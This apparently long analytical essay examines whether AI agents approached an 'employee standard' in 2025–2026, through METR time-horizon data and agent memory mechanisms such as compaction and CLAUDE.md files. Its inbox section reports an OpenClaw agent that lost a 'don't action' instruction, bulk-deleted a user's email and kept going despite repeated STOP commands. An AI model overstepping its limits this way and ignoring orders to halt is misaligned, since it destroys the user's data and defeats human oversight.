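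However, Karpathy had already stated the employee standard when he said that agents didn't work, and he described it as what the AI companies had in mind too. Altman's line about the workforce supports this. Computer use, continual learning and handling images and sound were on the list from the beginning, and none of them is mainly about code. Some people on the other side have also misremembered what Karpathy said in October. A January headline in The Decoder described him as "calling AI agents useless" three months earlier, though he had said in the October interview that he used them daily.

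So Karpathy's standard stayed the same, but he lost one of his reasons for thinking agents were far from meeting it. The more serious weakness is that the estimate has no checkpoints. If coding doesn't count against it, and computer use won't count once it works, a defender can dismiss each advance until 2035. Karpathy's own words suggest two fairer tests. One is whether an agent corrected once still behaves correctly a month later, without a person maintaining its notes. The other is whether a small business like Patel's would rather give a week of ordinary office work to an agent than to an intern. If agents passed both tests by 2028, the estimate would be wrong, even if they still needed improvement.

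### Mowshowitz's reply

Some readers thought ten years was far too long even before the November releases. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a decade "seems like an eternity to me on this". The number made sense to him only if Karpathy used "agent" to mean something that was essentially AGI, in which case ten years was "slow but less crazy". He thought missing context and trouble with particular tasks, especially computer use, were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence, and that much of this could be solved quickly if someone put in the work. The rapid rise in OSWorld-Verified scores over the winter supports his view on computer use so far.

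Mowshowitz also doubted that continual learning was a separate barrier. He argued that a developer can, in principle, put everything an agent needs to know into its context window, and that the industry had made remarkably little effort to imitate learning this way. He thought the real difference was that people need far fewer examples. The dispute depends mostly on whether good notes and a large context window can do the job of learning. If they can, the slowest item on Karpathy's list may not take long. But a context window is finite, and an employee learns far more in a year than fits into one.

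Mowshowitz also objected to Karpathy's method, which is to expect the next decade to resemble the last. Karpathy sees AI coding tools as continuous with code editors and search engines, which also sped up programming. Mowshowitz replied that investment had become enormous and AI was already speeding up AI research, so 2025 to 2035 should not look like 2015 to 2025. His argument seems better, though the winter produced only modest examples of this speedup, such as GPT-5.3-Codex helping to debug its own training and Karpathy's autoresearch runs.

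Mowshowitz and Karpathy disagreed less than the word "eternity" suggests. Mowshowitz agreed that calling 2025 the year of agents was premature, thought 2026 might deserve the name, and accepted Karpathy's trouble with nanochat as some evidence for longer timelines. He put expectations among people he followed at four to ten years. But when Patel observed that consultants and accountants had not become much more productive, Mowshowitz called it a "skill issue". He thought current models could already do much of an accountant's work and that accountants weren't using them well. That is possible, but the same reply could explain away almost any lack of results.

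### Coding across the threshold, other work not

Willison (2025) ended the year between the two camps. In his annual review, *2025*, he recalled starting the year with a prediction that agents would not happen, and he now called himself "half right". No assistant that does anything you ask had appeared, but agents were doing useful work over several steps, above all in coding and search. Search does not fit easily with the view that agents succeed only where a computer can check the result, because no automatic test can confirm a research report. A reader can follow the links, however, which may be enough of a check.

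In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software development, like much knowledge work, as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which someone decides what to build, someone builds it, and someone makes sure that what reaches the customer is right. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, building, but that the other two resist compression and better models alone won't change that. Willison (2026) agreed only in part, because AI also helped him decide and verify. He thought his remaining role was to deeply understand the problem and the solution his agents were building.

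If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the obstacle lies in the job rather than in the model, where Karpathy looked for it. But their argument is about replacing whole jobs. Interns mostly work in the middle layer, on tasks that someone else chooses and checks, so an agent could meet the intern version of Karpathy's standard while people kept the other two layers.

Another objection is that coding ability extends to other occupations, because much office work happens on computers and an agent that can write software can often write a program to do it. *Claude Codes* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called Opus 4.5 in Claude Code "basically AGI" because anyone could now have custom software made to a reasonable standard. Investors seemed to fear something similar. In early February, after Anthropic published add-ons that adapted its Cowork product to sales, finance and legal work,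 a sell-off erased about $285 billion from software, finance and asset management stocks, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Claude Code #4*. The sell-off reflected what investors expected of the add-ons and is not evidence that they worked.

By June 2026 Newport had found some people using agents in roughly the way Ball described, with less dramatic results. In *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, he talked to several small business owners who used AI heavily, mostly to write quick, rough software that simplified parts of their operations. It reminded him of a high school summer job writing small programs that helped a consulting firm manage timesheets and track equipment. Those programs had not put any consultants out of work, and he saw no sign that the new ones were replacing staff either. He had talked to only a handful of owners, all enthusiasts, but their experience fits the middle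 position well. Agents had begun to help with work outside software by writing software for it, while the owners still chose what to build and judged whether it was useful.

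## Whether the gain was a sudden step or a steady trend

Programmers who changed their minds that winter said agents had crossed a threshold within a few weeks. This matters for the ten-year estimate because a steady trend can be extended into a forecast, but a one-off jump may not recur. SWE-bench Verified can't settle whether they were right, since models were already scoring near its maximum. The longest record on a single scale comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

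### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run about 30 times faster. METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. If several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times as the task's length, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.

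Agents then attempt each task about eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents pass less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a skilled person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is shorter than h.

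The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. On a logarithmic scale the models lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days.

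### Opus 4.5 against the trend

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. On the new suite GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes (95% confidence interval 170 to 729). METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

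Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which many programmers remember as the turning point, 109 days after OpenAI released GPT-5. If horizons double every 131 days, they should grow by a factor of 2^(109/131), or 1.78, in that time, from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 380. Opus 4.5 reached about 320 minutes, a sixth below that trend. A doubling time of 89 days would give about 500 minutes. Judged only by these two models, horizons were doubling every 188 days, close to the long-run pace.

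On METR's older suite, though, the gain between the same two models was above trend. The horizon more than doubled in 109 days, from 138 minutes for GPT-5 to 289 for Opus 4.5. The suite's trend since 2023, a doubling every 165 days, predicted only about 218 minutes. The two suites' results differ mostly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks, while Opus 4.5's rose by 11%.

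Neither version can show whether there was a step, because the uncertainty for each model is larger than the disputed gap. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, says he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. At 3.5 hours, Opus 4.5 would be no improvement over GPT-5's score on the new suite, and at 6.5 it would be slightly above the 131-day trend.

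GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, looked even less like a break from the trend. On the older suite, METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called this an "on-trend improvement" on GPT-5. METR also gave it two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each, a stargazing guide and a text adventure game. It failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, although one attempt at the stargazing guide got notably further.

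### A bigger jump in February

METR's later estimates need careful reading because it corrected its method on 3 March 2026. Its curve-fitting had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, which pass most of the tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated their time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

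METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026). The correction lowered that estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. It also lowered the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex from the 6.5 hours reported in Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis* to about 5.8 hours. The table gives METR's 50% horizons in hours. Only numbers in the same column can be compared.

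| Model | Released | Older suite | January suite, before correction | January suite, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 2.3 | 3.6 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2.7 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – | – | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | – | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | – | 14.5 | 12.0 |

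In the corrected column, GPT-5.2's time horizon was an hour longer than Opus 4.5's, and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no further gain eight weeks later. Opus 4.6, released 73 days after Opus 4.5, had more than twice its horizon. The 131-day trend predicts about 7.2 hours for that date. If METR's data contain a step, it came in February, two months after the change Karpathy noticed in his own work.

Even the February step depends on a few tasks. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is almost exactly what the trend predicted. Most other models' horizons moved by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate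 because Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems.

A broader index, which combines results from many benchmarks, also shows no jump. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the model 156 points, against 152 for Opus 4.5 and 157 for GPT-5.2. METR, however, gave Opus 4.6 about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, which was released eight weeks earlier.

Opus 4.6 did surprise people who knew the trend well. In November, METR's deliberately aggressive upper estimate for OpenAI's models by April 2026, assuming the trend held, was 13 hours 25 minutes on the older suite. Opus 4.6 came close to that in February, though on different tasks. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a METR researcher reconsidered a 14 January forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 had since solved 14 of the 19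 longest software tasks in METR's suite at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The researcher now thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if it could be measured.

The evidence for faster progress is better over a longer period. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, compared with about 188 days for the whole series. In October 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reported that all eight later frontier models were above the trend set by earlier models. Their median horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one, though according to the paper, the choice of models and changes in the tasks may account for part of this. Kwa and colleagues had already suspected in early 2025 that the trend had sped up in 2024. Progress therefore seems to have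 sped up well before Karpathy's interview, and the winter's models mostly continued at that faster pace.

### How steady progress can feel sudden

Programmers could still have experienced a sudden jump, because the compounding of errors that Marcus cited against agents also magnifies small gains in reliability. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 36% of such jobs (0.98^50), and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 78%. Someone watching individual steps would hardly notice the improvement, even though the share of finished jobs more than doubles.

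We can connect this to METR's horizons through a very simple model in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which showed that the model fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The model gives an agent a constant chance of failing for each minute the work would take a human. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

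Under Ord's model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. Going from 98% to 99.5% success per step cuts the failure rate to a quarter, which takes two doublings, or about 260 days at the 131-day pace. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were 109 days apart. Over that period, the trend would raise an agent's completion rate on 50-step jobs from 36% to about 57%, and the gain METR measured on the January suite would raise it to about 51%. These improvements are smaller than the one in the textbook example, but they could be enough for an agent to reach the point Willison described, where handing over a job starts to save time.

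The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that failures are independent. Like Marcus's version, it also leaves out recovery from mistakes. If an agent still gets 2% of its steps wrong but catches and fixes three in four of those errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.5% and it finishes 78% of the jobs. Better recovery can therefore produce the same jump even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

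There is some evidence that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 had failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only two of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, a later model, failed for that reason. Ord nevertheless inferred from the good fit of his constant-failure-rate model that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, and he suggested that people might be better at correcting themselves. He also pointed out that averaging over people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

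An agent's failures on repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate doesn't mean a 50% chance on every task, and a programmer can learn which kinds of task an agent reliably gets right. A new model may always succeed at a kind of task that earlier models always failed. To someone who does a lot of that work, the gain would look like a sudden step even if the average over all tasks had risen smoothly.

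### The 80% horizon

On METR's older suite, the 80% horizon barely moved, though it should have risen if reliability had improved smoothly. METR put it at 26 minutes for GPT-5, about 30 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 for Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. METR explained the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons by saying that the model "differentially succeeds on longer tasks", in a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. METR's curve implies that Opus 4.5 would still fail nearly three in ten tasks that take a person an hour.

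Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.5 would be a little over an hour and a half. The measured 80% horizon was less than a third of that prediction. Taken at face value, the results suggest that Opus 4.5 became better at hard jobs without becoming more reliable on moderate ones. This fits poorly with the compounding explanation and with programmers' reports that they could now trust the output.

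However, the 80% figure is a weak measurement. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% one. METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. But the 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better. The penalty that METR removed in March had also lowered 80% horizons for every model, including Opus 4.5.

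The corrected 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, and METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double 80% horizons. The flat readings in late 2025 therefore don't prove that reliability had stalled, but they don't support the compounding explanation either. Testing that explanation directly would require data on success at each step, which METR doesn't record.

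### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are easier to hand over than most real work because they come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of an existing project and have results that a computer can score. METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with no background could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the code could do. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although the trend over time was similar for both kinds of task. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models are poor at reading the screen.

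The harness may also matter. METR mostly runs models in its own, while the programmers who noticed a leap were using Claude Code or Codex. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did significantly worse in OpenAI's Codex harness than in METR's, with an estimated horizon below an hour. METR suspected that Codex was designed for a different way of working. If so, improvements that come from a model working well with its product might not show up in METR's figures.

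The human times are uncertain too, particularly for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. By its analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, since overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. METR's rough adjustment for this would cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by another 25 to 40%, but METR was very unsure of the size of the effect.

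The test also had few tasks at the lengths where most of 2025's progress took place. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 in the range from one to four hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models were released 15 months apart and the later one was obviously better. If the test can't clearly separate those two, it is unlikely to show whether something unusual happened between November and February.

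The long-run trend in horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's score, so much of the error cancels out when models are compared. Horizons also grew from seconds to hours over six years, and a twofold error makes little difference to growth that large.

### After the suite ran out

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the January suite as "nearly saturated" by the end of February 2026 and said that METR would have to design longer tasks to measure stronger models. A suite can't be used to measure the task length at which a model fails half the time if the model passes most of the suite's longest tasks.

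METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, when it also noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In early September, Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's log, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, so the lack of newer measurements does not show whether progress slowed.

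METR still fits an exponential trend and says it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, though it can't measure 99% reliability without many more tasks. If that holds, the ten-year estimate looks long for self-contained software work. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their original, slower trend, and their central estimate was that agents would reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a month in mid-2029.

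The employee standard requires a success rate much higher than 50%. Under Ord's model, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the 131-day pace, the delay is a little over two years. With either delay, agents would complete month-long software tasks 99% of the time within Karpathy's decade. But the results for Opus 4.5 don't fit Ord's model well, so the real delay could be longer. Month-long jobs also usually involve working with other people, and no task in METR's suite requires an agent to interact with a person.

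## What agents remember within and between sessions

METR's tasks each start from scratch, so a long time horizon doesn't show whether an agent can use something it was told last week. Karpathy thought agents lacked this ability, telling Patel in October 2025, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Agents released that winter could work for much longer sessions, and many could keep notes, but people disagree about whether this is the kind of memory he meant.

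Agents kept pushing Karpathy to use a standard PyTorch component in nanochat. Suppose a user tells an agent once that the project has its own routine for synchronizing the processors and that it should leave the standard component out. Whether the agent remembers this a month later depends on where the software stores the instruction.

A language model can hold information in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or in its context window. Patel compared the two in the interview. Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights store roughly 0.07 bits per training token. A model holds about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy more or less agreed, and said this was why models have only a hazy recollection of their training data. An instruction typed into a session goes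 only into the context window. The model can use it precisely while it is there, but the weights don't change.

Karpathy said agents lack a phase like sleep. In that phase, the system would go over what had happened in a session, write training examples based on it and train on them, which would change its weights. He suggested that each person might get a small set of altered weights, made with a method called LoRA, rather than a whole separate model. That winter, Anthropic and OpenAI offered users better ways of deciding what goes into the context window, but no training of this kind.

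### What compaction keeps and drops

Compaction has the most direct effect on the user's instruction. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes a process that starts when the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default. Claude summarizes the session so far, the service drops every message before the summary, and Claude continues from the summary.

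In its default prompt for the summary, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention the user's preferences or prohibitions. If the user gave the instruction about PyTorch in the first hour and the agent has since worked on something else, a reasonable summary of the state and next steps could leave it out. The agent then has no sign that anything is missing, so it won't ask.

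Developers can reduce this risk by writing their own prompt, though it replaces the default and so has to cover everything else too. They can also pause the agent after the summary and put important messages back. A newer guide, Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, describes ways to keep recent messages word for word, which would preserve an instruction from ten minutes ago but not one from the start of the job.

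Claude Code's compaction preserves design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and discards redundant tool output, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's advice. Anthropic says that Claude Code then re-reads up to five of the files it has most recently modified, but a file longer than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a reference to its location. Suppose the user has told the agent to use their own routine instead of a standard component, and the summary omits that instruction. If the routine is in one of the shorter files, the agent may still work out from the code that it doesn't need the standard component. Users can also start compaction themselves and name what matters. Otherwise, in Anthropic's words, the summary keeps what the automatic pass "guesses is important".

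OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do this better. When a session nears the limit, Codex prunes the history and gives the model a fresh window, repeating this until the task is finished, which is how OpenAI could claim its day-long runs. The announcement does not explain the training, but presumably OpenAI gave the model tasks too long for one window and rewarded it for finishing them, so that it learned which details it would need later. If so, the model would learn to keep whatever helps complete a task, and that would include a user's coding preferences only if the scoring reflected them.

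OpenAI's version is also harder to check than Anthropic's, whose summaries are ordinary text that a developer can read. The compacted history that developers get back from OpenAI is encrypted, and the company calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". To find out whether the agent still knows about the PyTorch routine, a user has to ask it or watch what it does.

Models got better at working near the limit of the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's best coding model when Karpathy spoke, would finish tasks too early as it neared the limit, a habit some people called "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers worked around this by having the harness reset the context. The article cites the resets, and what the engineers saw when they ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness, as an example of how such workarounds become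 outdated as models improve. Karpathy also noticed this progress on coherence within a long job, but it doesn't help the agent remember anything once the job is over.

### Clearing old results

Context editing is a less drastic way to free up space than compaction, which rewrites the whole history. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes removing selected parts by rule, mainly old tool results and, if the developer wants, the model's earlier reasoning. An agent that has read 40 files no longer needs the full text of most of them. According to an Anthropic guide for developers, clearing removes a file's text but keeps the record that the agent read it, so the agent can open the file again. The user's instruction about PyTorch stays because it is a message, not a tool result.

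In September 2025, before Karpathy's interview, Anthropic released context editing and a memory tool that lets an agent write notes to storage outside the context window and read them later. Anthropic reported that on an internal test of multi-step searching, context editing alone improved performance by 29%, and the two together by 39%. In a separate test with 100 rounds of web searching, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context.

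Taken at face value, most of the gain came from throwing material away, and the notes added less. But the figures are hard to interpret because, according to AI Engineer's write-up of a talk about the tools, Anthropic gave no baseline score, sample size or exact scoring method, and didn't say whether 39% was a relative or an absolute gain. The tests also measured how well an agent completes a search, not whether it follows a user's correction in a later session. To test that, researchers could give an agent a correction, start several new sessions on related work and count how often it repeated the mistake.

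### Notes that outlast the session

Each new Claude Code session starts with an empty context window, so anything the agent still knows about the project has to come from files. The best-known one is CLAUDE.md, a plain text file of instructions that the user writes and Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Anthropic recommends adding to it when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user repeats a correction from the last session. This is sensible advice, but it is needed because of the problem Karpathy complained about, that the agent won't remember what the user tells it unless the user writes it down in the right place.

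Where an instruction is stored matters because of compaction. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md in a project's main folder from disk after each compaction, so an instruction stored there is much less likely to be lost than one given in conversation. Instructions in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md reload only when the agent next reads a file that triggers them. If the PyTorch rule is in the training code's subfolder and the agent writes a new training script somewhere else after a compaction, it may never see the rule.

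An agent may load a rule and still not follow it. Anthropic says that Claude treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises keeping each file under 200 lines, because Claude is less likely to comply with longer ones, and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. Someone who added a one-line rule every working day would reach 200 lines in about nine months, unless they shortened or merged rules.

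*How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* recommends recording the reason for an important decision, because a later reader can't judge a bare instruction when requirements change. For example, "Don't use the standard PyTorch component" is fine until someone wants to train on hundreds of machines and the short routine used in its place no longer works. A colleague who remembered the original conversation would probably raise the question, but an agent that has only the one-line rule might obey it.

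Auto memory removes some of this work because Claude writes the notes itself, based on the user's corrections and preferences. According to an April 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes (about 4,000 words of English) in each session. Auto memory comes closest to what Karpathy asked for, since the user can just tell the agent. But an instruction can still be lost if Claude doesn't record it, or if the notes grow and push it past the cut-off. The notes also belong to one copy of a project, so a preference learned in nanochat doesn't automatically carry over to the next project, whereas a junior programmer would remember it.

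Progress notes pass unfinished work from one session to the next. In November 2025 Anthropic published a design for agents whose projects don't fit in one context window. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". In the design, an initializer agent sets up the project, and a coding agent then does the work. According to AI Engineer, the initializer takes a request such as building a copy of Slack and turns it into files that persist, including a list of features, so the agent in the next session can see what is left to build. A feature list is a poor place for the PyTorch instruction, though, because it describes what the program should do, not how the user wants it written.

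Researchers who evaluate agents also expect compaction to lose information. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, can warn a model before compaction so that it can save what it needs to memory, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. This makes losses less likely, but the model still has to predict which details it will need.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, described connecting OpenClaw, an agent running on her own Mac mini, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

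The screenshot Yue posted shows the agent running commands to delete her mail in bulk. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

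Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported attempt to delete her emails. Yue's explanation is plausible, since the same instruction had worked on an inbox too small to fill the context window, but it is her own diagnosis and she had doubts about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files. She said she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out.

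Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages she sent after it started deleting. Perhaps the software didn't pass new messages to the model until the current run ended, or the model received them and kept deleting. Either would be a serious fault, but not a memory failure.

This single case on one harness shows little about how often compaction loses instructions, but it does show why such losses are hard to catch. Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox, which could not have revealed a fault that appears only when the context window fills up.

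A safeguard outside the agent's memory could have prevented the deletion. Anthropic advises Claude Code users who need to block an action to use a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool and can block the call. A hook that required confirmation for every deletion would have worked whatever the summary left out. Needing such a safeguard doesn't make an agent worse than an intern, since companies restrict what new employees can delete too, but an intern told not to delete anything without asking would rarely forget halfway through the job.

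Goldman also quotes Shyamal Anadkat, who used to work on applied AI at OpenAI, as saying that memory in many agents is "either nonexistent or fragile". He thought agents needed to maintain a coherent picture of a user's work, priorities and constraints, which would include instructions like Yue's.

### Whether notes can stand in for learning

Some people think notes and a large enough context window will give agents the memory they need. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that using Claude Code across his whole computer was the beginning of models "feeling like they're continually learning". He didn't claim that they were actually learning continually, and he wrote the reminders himself, adding them to CLAUDE.md when Claude made a mistake or did something he didn't like. He also quoted Doug O'Laughlin, who said that Claude with a context window 100 times larger and 100 times the speed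 would be AGI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller argument in February 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel, who employs video editors, asked him about that job. Over several months, an editor learns what Patel and his audience like. Patel said language models can do perhaps a "seven-out-of-ten job" of picking good clips from a transcript, but he couldn't help them improve as he could a person, so he still hired people. He was applying almost exactly Karpathy's employee standard to a task that needs only text.

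Amodei answered partly with the example of coding, saying that engineers rarely complained that Claude hadn't worked at the company for a year. Patel suspected this was because programming has an external memory, the codebase, and few other jobs have anything similar. Amodei took that as support for his own view. He argued that if a model can read the code and then know what a new employee would need six months to learn, reading has replaced learning on the job.

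He argued more generally that broad training gives a model far more knowledge than any one person has, and that what it picks up from its context window is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said the two together may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", although he was not sure. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

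Amodei said that a million tokens could be worth days of human learning. If they are worth one working week, the six months that Patel's editor needs would take roughly 26 million tokens. O'Laughlin's guess of 100 times Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window gives a similar total, 20 million. At Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token, 26 million tokens would take up more than eight terabytes of fast memory for a single user. Newer models may store the same text more compactly, but the memory required is still considerable. Amodei was referring to this kind of demand when he called long context an "engineering and inference problem".

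Patel also said that people find models get worse at using a very long context. Amodei replied that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it later offers to users. If he is right, companies can fix it by training on longer ones. However, Anthropic, where he is chief executive, tells developers that models struggle to maintain focus as conversations get longer. Partly for that reason, it recommends using compaction to keep the context short. That advice describes current models, so it doesn't conflict with Amodei's hope of making contexts much longer, but for the time being a user couldn't simply keep everything.

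The instruction about PyTorch fits in a sentence, and a note in the main CLAUDE.md would usually be enough. Much of what employees learn about a particular workplace is like this, and it was a mistake to think that every such fact needed a change to the weights. But Karpathy didn't blame the agents' failures on nanochat on a missing fact. He told Patel that they had "too much memory" of the typical ways of doing things on the internet. That habit came from training, and a note only adds text to counter it, while changing the weights could weaken the habit itself.

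Patel's editors are a harder case still, because much of what they know has never been written down. Patel could note that he prefers short introductions, but he probably couldn't list everything that makes one clip better than another. Amodei answered that an agent could study past edits, look at how people responded to earlier episodes, and ask Patel and his staff questions. That might work, and people learn in much the same way. But it would quickly fill the context window, and the agent's conclusions would have to be summarized before it could use them the following month.

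Amodei sells the product, so his optimism needs some discounting. He put the chance that an AI could match an editor with six months' experience at about 50/50 within one to three years, and at 95% or more within ten. He and Karpathy therefore agree that ten years is probably enough, but disagree about whether most of that time is needed. Mowshowitz had taken a position close to Amodei's in October, and thought the industry had hardly tried. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* and other documentation on these files suggest that it was trying harder by 2026.

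### Continual learning in late 2026

A year after Karpathy's interview, the main products still relied on text for memory. In late 2026 Anthropic told users that each Claude Code session "begins with a fresh context window" and that knowledge carried over between sessions in two ways, through the user's CLAUDE.md files and Claude's own notes. OpenAI still recommended compaction for long sessions with GPT-6.2 Astra. AI companies may have had continual learning working in their laboratories, but neither product used it to make an agent remember a user's correction.

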